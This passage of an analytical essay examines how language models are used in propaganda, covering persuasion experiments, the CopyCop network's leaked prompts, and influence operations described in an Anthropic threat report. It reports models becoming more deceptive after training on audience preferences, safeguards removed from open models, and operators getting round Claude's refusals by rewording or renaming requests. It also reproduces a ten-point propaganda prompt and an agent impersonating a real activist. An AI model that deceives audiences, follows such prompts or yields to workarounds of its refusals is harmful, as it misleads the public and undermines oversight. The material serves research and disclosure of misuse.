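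After this training, one pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the description had not mentioned silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the news report had said at least 78. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task and model | Gain over untrained model (points) | Outputs flagged as deceptive, before and after |
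|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou's abstract reports the rises in relative terms, which makes them look bigger. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's in the sales task, about three more deceptive pitches among 1,024 products. The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the gain comes from the simpler training method, under which deception rose by less than 6%.

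Deception and success also don't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no extra customers. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou report this fall as an exception to their general finding, but it shows that training on an audience's preferences can make a model more truthful as well as less.

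They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the improvement was not limited to the simulated customers. Most of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o considered honest. If 2.6% of the pitches were deceptive and people had chosen every one of them, that would have raised the trained model's score little more than one point above 50%.

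A simulated audience is useful for studying the training process because it can judge thousands of pairs of messages at little cost, and researchers can repeat the experiment with a different audience, as El and Zou did. But it can't show what happens after the sale. The simulated customers never saw the product, so they couldn't find out that the case wasn't silicone, ask for a refund or write an angry review. In terms of the cost model, El and Zou's set-up fixed the cost of a bad output at zero. A company that selects adverts by clicks has real customers, but they too click before seeing the product. The experiment therefore shows that models can become more deceptive when deception costs the seller nothing, but it doesn't show how far complaints and lost customers would limit this.

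### Facts against conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence that good arguments matter comes from attempts to talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

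On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. Beliefs in the first experiment had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the conversations did not significantly reduce their belief in it. This suggests that the conversations didn't lower belief in every conspiracy participants named, though the group was very small.

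In 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning about the paper. According to Meagan Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and still show that belief fell by about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

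*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what makes conversations with a model persuasive by changing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 participants. The persuasive effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or arguments. Telling people beforehand that the model would try to change their minds made little difference, as did presenting the exchange as a debate, halving the length of the replies or replacing the conversation with a single tailored message.

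Two other studies complicate this slightly. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tailored a model's arguments to either the information or the values of 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Both versions reduced the belief, with no significant difference between them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. The model had few facts about the attack to use, but the conversations still reduced belief in conspiracies about it. In a later version of the study, after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, more was known and the model relied heavily on facts about the gunman.

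*Just the Facts* shows that people respond to evidence. The version that failed had no evidence, true or false, so the paper doesn't show that the evidence has to be true. A propagandist can give readers plenty of what looks like evidence.

### The same chatbot arguing for the conspiracy

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this more directly. They asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The four experiments had 3,996 participants, and about nine in ten of the theories they named were false. Afterwards, the researchers told all the deceived participants about the deception and had the model correct its false claims.

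The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference between the two sides was not statistically significant in either experiment, even though 23% of the ordinary model's claims for the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they had heard more new information from that side.

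Arguing for the truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The corrections at the end more than cancelled the model's influence, leaving people less inclined to believe the theory than at the start. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing a theory debunked made them much less willing to share posts supporting it, while hearing it promoted had little effect. This matters to a propagandist who wants readers to spread the message as well as believe it, although nobody in the experiment published their posts.

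### Not needing the truth and gaining from falsehood

These results show fairly clearly that a persuasive text doesn't have to be true. Whether falsehood makes it more persuasive probably depends on what the text argues for.

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments on both sides. Arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, nearly as much as before, but arguments for them raised it by only 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. These conversations made up 15% of the total and lowered belief by 14 points on average. In the rest, the truthful case for a theory was still only 64% as effective as the unrestricted one, so permission to lie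 seems to have accounted for about a third of the effect.

Another result from the same study makes that estimate less certain. In the second experiment, where the model was free to lie, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. The model could mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Perhaps the instruction to be truthful also made the model more hesitant, and this explains part of the drop in persuasion. Or perhaps the most accurate conversations were about theories with more true facts in their favour, so the model had less need to lie. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, and it can't separate these explanations.

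In the fourth experiment, the newer models that made more false claims weren't more persuasive either. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points. Grok 4 made them 82% of the time and raised belief by 21 points, and Gemini 3 Pro made them 89% of the time and raised it by 16. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ in many ways besides honesty.

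The British political experiments found no gain from fabrication, while this one found some. A likely reason is that most political positions have true facts on their side. Someone arguing for lower taxes can find plenty of accurate statistics, so an invented one adds little, but those statistics soon run out for someone arguing that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. If that is right, a model's errors make almost no difference to an operator promoting an ordinary political opinion, so checking the facts isn't worth a reviewer's wage. For an operator promoting a false story, a model that produces only true statements is a worse tool.

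Such an operator does need to catch a model that argues for the wrong side. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, lowering average belief by 14 points. On Musser's average figures, using a model to draft posts for human review saves money only if at least 25% of the drafts are usable. If the operator were ordering posts instead of conversations and only 21% were usable, even reviewing them would not save money, and publishing the posts unread would turn readers against the story.

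## CopyCop: news sites that published their own prompts

Publishers seldom admit that they don't read a model's output, so outsiders usually have to guess. CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites, published some articles with the model's remarks, or the operator's instructions to it, still in the text, which suggests that nobody read those articles before they went online.

The network serves Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation (a covert or deceptive effort to change a target audience's opinions). Storm-1516 spreads invented scandals, many of them about Ukraine's government. Members of the US Congress repeated its false claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, analysed 77 Storm-1516 campaigns in a report released by its parent body, the SGDSN, in May 2025. The French government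 condemned the campaigns the same day in the Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). By then, VIGINUM had tied 293 websites to CopyCop. Recorded Future, the security company whose research division Insikt Group named the network, counted more than 300 new sites in 2025 in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025).

Both organisations say the sites are run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. Recorded Future thinks Russian military intelligence, the GRU, and a Moscow think tank very likely support him. Dougan has said he owns some of the sites but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that the European Union sanctioned him in December 2025. Storm-1516 continued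 after the sanctions. VIGINUM's deputy head told IRIS (2026), a French research institute, that the operation had targeted France's municipal elections in March 2026, and DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) still ranked it among the most active Russian operations in July.

### From copying articles to rewriting them

One of Dougan's early sites, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet. When it began using a language model, researchers could still download almost everything it had published. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and often replaced the original outlet's name with its own. After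 that date, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles that other outlets had published the same day. One of the first rewritten articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News.

After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared the new output with the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down for two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

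The site's subjects changed too. A site that copies articles needs sources that already have the right slant, whereas a model can add the slant to a mainstream report or translate a Russian one. An automatic classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 for whether they mentioned guns, and the average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. They also report that topic diversity, measured as entropy, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But they averaged the entropy of individual articles, so the increase shows that single articles mixed more topics and is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more of them.

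To test persuasiveness, the researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible with either set of articles.

DCWeekly had been stealing its articles, which costs even less than the cheap human writers in Musser's cost model, so using a language model saved the operators no wages. It let them choose the tone of their articles and publish text that a search engine could not trace to its source, apparently without making the articles less convincing. The survey is weak evidence about embarrassing mistakes, though, because only a few of DCWeekly's articles contained the model's notes and a random sample of ten could easily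 include none.

### How an article reaches the sites

CopyCop later applied the same method to many sites at once. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reconstructed the process from traces on twelve of them. The operators take an article and its picture from a real outlet, such as Fox News, Al Jazeera or the French newspaper *La Croix*. They often keep the picture's original file name, and some of these names were Cyrillic headlines from the Russian site Gazeta.ru. A language model then translates the article if necessary and rewrites it with the political slant specified in the prompt. The site apparently publishes the result automatically, since most of the sites posted on similar schedules and each seemed to upload something every hour. By March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's.

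A model may also have helped to choose the articles. Some of DCWeekly's texts included an importance score and a short explanation, such as 75 for a report about alleged abuses at the American tax authority. Wack and colleagues could not tell whether a program used these scores to pick articles or a person consulted them.

The scores are examples of *prompt leaks*, which are instructions to a model, or its comments on them, that an operator accidentally leaves in published text. Recorded Future found the same leaked prompt in more than 90 articles on one British-themed site. It was an instruction to rewrite French news "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration".

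Early leaks pointed to OpenAI's models. By 2025 the operators had very likely moved to "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Other developers make such versions by removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. Recorded Future drew on several pieces of evidence:

- A leaked message from February 2025 gave January 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge, close to the date that Recorded Future gives for its candidate.
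- At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama.
- In an interview with French television, his screen showed a script for a program that runs models on one's own computer.

The company named two likely versions, Dolphin and Lexi, mainly because they were the most popular, so this part of the identification is only a reasonable guess.

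No AI company monitors a model that runs on the operator's own server, but such a model may also make more mistakes. Recorded Future notes that removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. One published article contained a reply from the model saying that the text it had received was unclear, with a question about what to put in the JSON response. JSON is a format for passing data between programs, so the operators had probably set up software that posted the model's answers as news, including this one.

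### A ten-point checklist above the news

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces across the French part of the network. They collected 2,646 articles from 84 sites, dated between December 2024 and December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 articles on similar subjects that journalists wrote for 12 mainstream sources over the same period. Sites were going offline as investigators exposed them, so the researchers took what they could still reach, and the CopyCop articles are not a random sample.

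They had another language model, Qwen3.6-35B, read every CopyCop article and pick out any passage that looked like a leak. The model labelled each flagged article by the most serious type of leak it found. It flagged articles on 50 of the 84 sites.

| Type of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention Macron |
| A stated persona | 81 | The writer is an "expert with over 30 years of experience" |
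| Stray English | 42 | The phrase "But may be que" in a French text |

That makes 238 articles, or 9% of the total. The figure is approximate because Icard and colleagues did not compare the labels with human judgements or report running the detector on the press articles, which would have shown how often it raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2% of clean articles, about 50 of the 238 would be mistakes. Some of the stray English looks doubtful, such as an invitation to subscribe and get the latest posts by email, which may come from the website's software rather than the model.

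The clearest leak needs no detector. An article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, opened with a checklist in English in which the model went through ten instructions and recorded how it had dealt with each. It had to:

1. extract the article
2. rewrite it in French
3. make it different while keeping its essence
4. leave out any mention of other media
5. condemn Macron
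6. condemn Zelensky
7. condemn Ukraine's military leadership
8. focus on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them
9. speak positively of Vladimir Putin
10. add nobody whom the original didn't mention

The article below the checklist is poor propaganda. It praises Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision", but it also rejects conspiracy theories and says that the accusations it repeats lack proof. It then tells the story a second time under a new headline. The checklist marks the condemnation of Macron as done and quotes "We firmly oppose" as evidence, but in the article those words refer to conspiracy theories, and Macron is never mentioned. A person comparing the article with the instructions would have noticed this within a minute or two, whereas a program that relied on the model's own report would have approved the article.

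Icard and colleagues also looked for signs of these instructions in the rest of the articles. The share of an article's sentences that contained a quotation averaged 11% on the CopyCop sites and 32% in the press, as one might expect if the model had been instructed to leave out other media. CopyCop's articles also used more vague and subjective language, and they were more negative, increasingly so towards the end. Even after the researchers had removed duplicates, nearly 10% of CopyCop's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in the press.

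These differences fit the checklist but don't show that every article came from the same prompt. Propaganda tends to be more negative and to cite fewer sources whoever writes it, and a model can drop quotations just by paraphrasing. The comments in other articles are better evidence that similar instructions were widely used, because a model would not normally remark that the original article doesn't mention Macron unless the prompt asked for something about him.

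### Inferring the model from its edits

The checklist doesn't name the model that wrote it. To test Recorded Future's identification, Icard and colleagues used a method called RAIDAR, which relies on the tendency of language models to make fewer changes when rewriting machine-written text than human text. If a Llama model produced the articles, Llama models should make relatively few changes when rewriting them.

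The researchers had seven models rewrite every article in both collections, with seven different prompts. They scored each rewrite as

1 − (number of single-character edits)/(length of the longer text)

so a rewrite that changes 30 characters in a text of 300 scores 0.9, and an unchanged text scores 1. All three Llama models they tried, including Dolphin and Lexi, changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles, as predicted. But so did Mistral and a model derived from it, Zephyr, which nobody had suspected, and Mistral showed the largest difference of all. Qwen2 showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more.

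The result is consistent with Llama but doesn't identify it as the source. CopyCop's articles also differ from the press in style and subject, and a model may change little in plain, repetitive prose, whoever wrote it. The leaks are stronger evidence that a language model wrote these texts, since a human journalist wouldn't end a report by confirming that the requested tone had been applied.

### What the leaks prove about human checks

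A leak is good evidence that nobody carefully read the article containing it before publication. The Maxwell article had ten points in English before the first line of French, so it is hard to believe that a person read it before it went online. A hurried reader might miss a stray English word, but most of the 238 flagged articles probably went out without a careful reading.

It is unclear whether anyone read the other 2,408 articles before publication. A reviewer who removes leaks leaves no trace, so we can't tell from the share of published articles with leaks how many drafts somebody checked. If 9% of the model's drafts contained leaks and nobody read any of them, 9% of the published articles would contain leaks. The share would be almost the same if one draft in six contained a leak and a reviewer read half the drafts and threw out those with leaks.

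Perhaps the operators only checked samples. If 9% of articles leak, someone who reads ten at random has a 61% chance of finding at least one leak, and someone who reads thirty has a 94% chance. Regular sampling should therefore have revealed the problem quickly, although leaks were unevenly spread and the detector found none on 34 of the 84 sites. The persona leaks came mainly from one site, as did the 90 copies of the Macron prompt in 2024. An operator could have missed these by testing the prompts only on other sites or reading only a few early drafts. In either case, nobody was reading the affected site often enough to stop a recurring error.

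Or the operators may have seen the leaks and judged them harmless. The evidence is mixed. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found fewer traces of language models on the sites that appeared after its first report, and took this as a sign that the operators wanted to hide them. The operators also moved the new sites to servers in the United States and stopped using a visitor counter that had helped investigators connect the old ones, which suggests some concern about exposure. But leaks turned up again in 2025, and a simple search for phrases such as "this rewrite" would have caught some of them.

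A leak probably did the operators little harm. Investigators found most of the sites through shared servers, security certificates, file names and registration patterns, so removing every leak would not have hidden the network. The operators could also replace whatever they lost. Within three days of Recorded Future's first report, they registered nearly all of 120 new web addresses, and VIGINUM counted at least 84 registered on a single day. By the rule for skipping the check, paying a reader is worthwhile only if each leak costs the operator more than about a dollar, assuming that a minute's reading costs 9 cents (Musser's midpoint wage) and 9% of articles contain a leak.

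People did work on the parts of the operation that were meant to spread. According to the SGDSN report, Storm-1516 hired actors whose language or appearance suited each story, and it sometimes spent weeks preparing a fake whistleblower's account. One account holder in the United States admitted taking $100 for a post. A South African news site said an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish an article. The quality was still uneven, and many of the actors in the French and English videos had strong Eastern European accents.

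This division of labour supports the claim that human checks disappear first where errors matter little to the publisher. It also counts against the rival explanation that people stop reading because a program does the checking for them. Software seems to have posted CopyCop's articles, but if any program checked them first, it let through a checklist and a request for clarification. One case from June 2025 fits the claim less well. Silver City News, an American-themed CopyCop site, ran an "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine, and other Russian networks then spread the story. The article ended with a note from the model about the aims of its rewrite. Recorded Future counts the article among CopyCop's original stories, so the lack of checking was not confined to the filler.

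### Who read the sites

The rewritten news seems to have reached very few people. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that it had received "little to no amplification on social media", except on one new French site that carried stories probably written by people. A year later, 29 of 35 new American-themed sites were republishing rewritten news and had neither carried one of CopyCop's own stories nor been mentioned on social media.

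The invented scandals spread much further. A false accusation of sexual assault against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 2024, drew more than five million views on X in under 24 hours, according to the SGDSN report. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 194 million views for 20 Storm-1516 claims in France between January 2025 and February 2026. Views of a post are not visits to a website, and they can include bots, repeat viewers and people who don't believe the story. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach the third or fourth of six steps on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation by how far it spreads beyond its own accounts.

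The filler may make the deception more convincing even if nobody reads it. Someone who follows a link to a story about Zelensky's yachts and glances at the front page will see what looks like a working newspaper, with sport, crime and local politics. A mistake in an article that this visitor never opens does not weaken the deception. The millions of views belong mainly to stories that the operators planned, filmed and paid others to spread, so they are not evidence that unread machine text persuades people.

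Some propaganda may be meant for chatbots rather than human visitors. The Pravda network, which VIGINUM calls Portal Kombat, probably publishes even more than CopyCop, and its pages could influence chatbots that use text from the web for training or search. Dougan described influencing chatbots as an aim in January 2025. Recorded Future warns that a chatbot could treat a story as confirmed when it appears on several sites, even if they all belong to the same campaign. NewsGuard has reported that the network's propaganda has already reached Western AI tools. It is harder to establish how much this matters, because a chatbot may repeat such a page only when a question is so obscure that few better pages exist. Clumsy sentences would matter even less to an operator trying to influence chatbots than they do on CopyCop, but a leaked prompt could still be a handicap, because developers can filter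 out pages that contain a chatbot's stock phrases.

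## Influence operations of 2026, with and without human editors

CopyCop's leaks were lucky for investigators. Most influence operations leave no such traces, and their published text rarely shows whether anyone read it first. AI companies can see an earlier stage: the prompts that operators send to their models and the drafts they get back. In a threat report in September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described nine influence operations that it had found and banned. Some published Claude's text more or less directly, while others had editors or an approval committee.

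Anthropic cannot see what happens to a text after it leaves Claude, so a person may have checked it even where Anthropic mentions no reader. Anthropic can also report only the operations it catches. An operator who runs an open model on a private server, as CopyCop's operator very likely did, may never appear in an AI company's report, and nobody knows whether such operators check their text more or less than the ones who got caught.

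### Nine operations and how far they spread

Anthropic rated eight of the nine on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, published in 2020. An operation's content falls into one of six categories:

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading to new communities.
3. It spreads to new communities on several platforms.
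4. News media outside the social networks pick it up.
5. Celebrities or politicians repeat it or respond to it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or a call for violence.

The scale does not measure how many people believed the content, or whether it changed anyone's mind.

| Operation | Purpose | Human role | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Slanted news, probably for paying clients | Wrote the prompts; no reviewer mentioned | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Two |
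| Operator in Bangladesh | Support for the Awami League party | Wrote the scripts; minimal oversight afterwards | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Turkish technology company | Election manipulation in Malaysia, as a paid service | Worked on accusations against opponents; news rewriting automated | About 1,000 fake accounts, a news site, dossiers | Two |
| Operator in Kenya | Praise for the government, attacks on the opposition | Chose topics and talking points | Batches of 50 posts | One |
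| Operator linked to UAE officials | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One person directed hundreds of sessions | About 300 influencer accounts, reports, UN testimony | Three |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | State propaganda at home and abroad | Officials planned; dozens of activists repackaged material | Manuals, campaign plans, posts in at least six languages | Three |
| Network aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK | Support for the group's leader | Correctors, managers and an approval committee | Posts, videos, live conversations | Two |
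| Russian state-media staff | Kremlin-aligned news for several regions | Professional editors | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | Not given |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Pro-Russian, anti-French news | Operator directed a radio station's staff | Daily scripts and posts, forged documents | Four |

The ratings are less consistent than they look. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts. That fits Nimmo's definition of Category Two, which is the rating Anthropic gave the French and Malaysian networks on similar evidence. A difference of one category therefore means little, though the only operation rated Category Four did have a radio station.

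### Straight from the model to the public

The French agency, LKM Company, used a single Claude account to supply articles in about 20 languages to about 70 fake local news sites. Its prompts always specified the same structure so that software could publish the result: formatted text, an exact length and three or four links to other articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and produced others by rewriting a real journalist's report with a political slant. The agency sometimes ordered opposite slants on the same report for different audiences.

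Reading all 8,913 articles at five minutes each would have taken about 740 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, and the reader would have had to know roughly 20 languages. A mistake would have done the agency very little harm. Anthropic says that the articles were meant to raise the sites' rankings in search engines, which an awkward paragraph doesn't hurt much.

Anthropic suspects that the agency had one or more customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, though it couldn't confirm who they were. It describes the Congo as a heavy focus, but the 318 articles on the subject make up less than 4% of the total. Much of the rest may have been filler to make the sites look like newspapers, as on CopyCop's sites.

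The mistake that exposed the network came on 11 September 2025, when its sites published almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared their hosting, so investigators could connect them all to one operator. A person checking the articles one at a time would probably have missed the mistake, because each article may have looked fine on its own. In the cost model, the risk that a bad post exposes the rest of a network is a reason to pay a reviewer, but reviewing texts one at a time does not prevent this kind of exposure.

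In Bangladesh, one person used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 picture descriptions from Claude. Anthropic's totals correspond to about 100 batches. Other software turned the text into audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube well in advance. The operator, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake," wanted the stories to be simple enough for villagers with limited literacy. The stories favoured the Awami League, which lost power in an uprising in 2024.

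Oversight was probably missing here because there was not much to check. The operator had ordered invented stories, so a factual error couldn't spoil them. A refusal by the model, or a story that favoured the wrong party, could have done some damage, but the operator would have lost only a video and perhaps a channel. Cost does not explain the lack of oversight, since one person could have read all 300 short stories in about ten hours and the queue left plenty of time.

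In the Malaysian case, the Istanbul-based firm BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse. It collected real reporting and had Claude rewrite it for publication under invented names. Anthropic does not mention anyone reading the rewritten articles. The firm also produced dossiers making accusations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude's own research found no support for these accusations. The operator worked closely with Claude on the dossiers, negotiating over the wording when it refused. The firm thus spent more human time on the text that mattered more to it, as the first claim predicts, although some of that time went on getting round refusals rather than checking.

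### Editors who removed the caveats

Russian state media involved far more people. Anthropic banned four accounts whose owners used Claude for work that ended up at outlets such as Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One owner was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into articles in Russian. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik under the supervision of one of its presenters. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster used Claude for captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

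These outlets had good reason to keep their editors, since they publish under their own names and can't quietly correct a caption during a live broadcast. But the editing was not meant to make the text accurate. In a case connected to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The former editor-in-chief also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

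Even in these newsrooms, Claude had taken over part of the editors' work. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a sub-editor, who normally checks and shortens other people's writing. With Claude, one member of staff could produce far more than before. Anthropic does not know what share of the outlets' output involved Claude, so the cases can't show how much human checking had already been lost.

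In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created in 2017. The operator also had Claude draw up criteria for scoring the staff's articles and recommend which employees to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude flagged the criteria as political, the operator gave them neutral names and carried on. Propagandists can therefore also automate checks for political loyalty, at least in articles written by people.

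### A committee that could not read everything

Anthropic linked the network with the most formal review to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front. At least four of the people involved worked for the front's media outlets. Content passed from correctors to managers, and a committee had to approve it. The network still reached only Category Two because it distributed its material mainly through its own television, radio and social media accounts.

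The same people shared an agent, a model set up to carry out a series of actions without a prompt for each one. They gave it files of standing instructions, including approved sources and banned words, which it kept between sessions, so it could go on producing content without anyone directing each session. The files did part of an editor's job in advance by making unwanted output less likely, but unlike an editor, they could not stop a bad text once the model had written it.

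The network also had the agent impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. A committee can hardly approve each reply in a live conversation, and Anthropic does not say whether anyone watched the messages go out.

If nobody checked the replies, this case counts against the claim that error-tolerant uses lose their human checks first. One odd reply could have made a contact suspicious and exposed the impersonation, so an error could do much more harm to the operation here than in an Instagram post. Yet a committee reviewed the post. Speed is a better explanation than error tolerance. The contacts also had more at stake than the network did, because some of them lived in Iran, where talking politics with the wrong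 person can lead to arrest.

### Fifty posts at a time

The operator in Kenya decided what to say before using the model, and in several sessions gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags. Claude turned them into 50 posts that were supposed to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others suggested that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

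Talking points raise the share of usable posts, because the model has fewer chances to choose the wrong argument. But they don't replace a human check, which would require the operator to read the 50 posts afterwards. Anthropic's account does not establish whether the operator did. Some batches came with a button that copied all 50 posts at once, which would have made it very easy to publish them unread. Anthropic found no sign that the posts influenced anyone outside a small circle of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

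The operator used the same template, word for word, to promote Kenyan retail brands. In one case Claude turned an advertisement into a series of apparently personal posts, with a link in every fifth one. The method evidently didn't depend on whether the operator was promoting a minister or a shop. Both jobs needed many plausible remarks, and a weak one among 50 did the customer little harm.

The operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates shows that errors can matter much more in some parts of a campaign than in others. Its operator gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a file that, in hundreds of sessions, set the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood. A clumsy post from one of roughly 300 influencer accounts would have mattered little. But the operator also had Claude write speeches for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council,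 on the condition that neither speaker mention the UAE. A single slip there could have exposed the deception to diplomats. Anthropic says in its overview that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says that it couldn't confirm whether the testimony reached its audience.

### Campaigns run by agents

Later in September, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), in the New York Times, described operations with even less human involvement. According to unnamed American officials and security researchers, operators in Iran, China and Israel built agents from Chinese open models and released hundreds of them on social media. The agents opened fake accounts, wrote the posts and coordinated their messages. The officials said it was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models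 had handled every stage of a campaign.

The officials also called the campaigns crude. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a fuller text reprinted by ChinaTechNews, attributes the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as Americans in big cities, posted memes against the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts in the first half of the year.

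A following of 80,000 is more than Anthropic could show in most of its cases, but it is hard to interpret. The reprinted article does not say how many accounts shared those followers, how many of the followers were fake, or how often they saw a post. It also gives no examples of the errors that made the campaigns crude. A reader could have caught these errors if they were in the text, but they may have been patterns in the accounts' behaviour that reading the posts would not reveal.

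American officials said that the agents of IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, created thousands of accounts to comment on Israel's coming election, posting both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that this was an influence campaign and called it defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. According to The Jerusalem Post's (2026) summary of his account, the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to the agents, but only about 1,000 worked, and their comments were not very successful.

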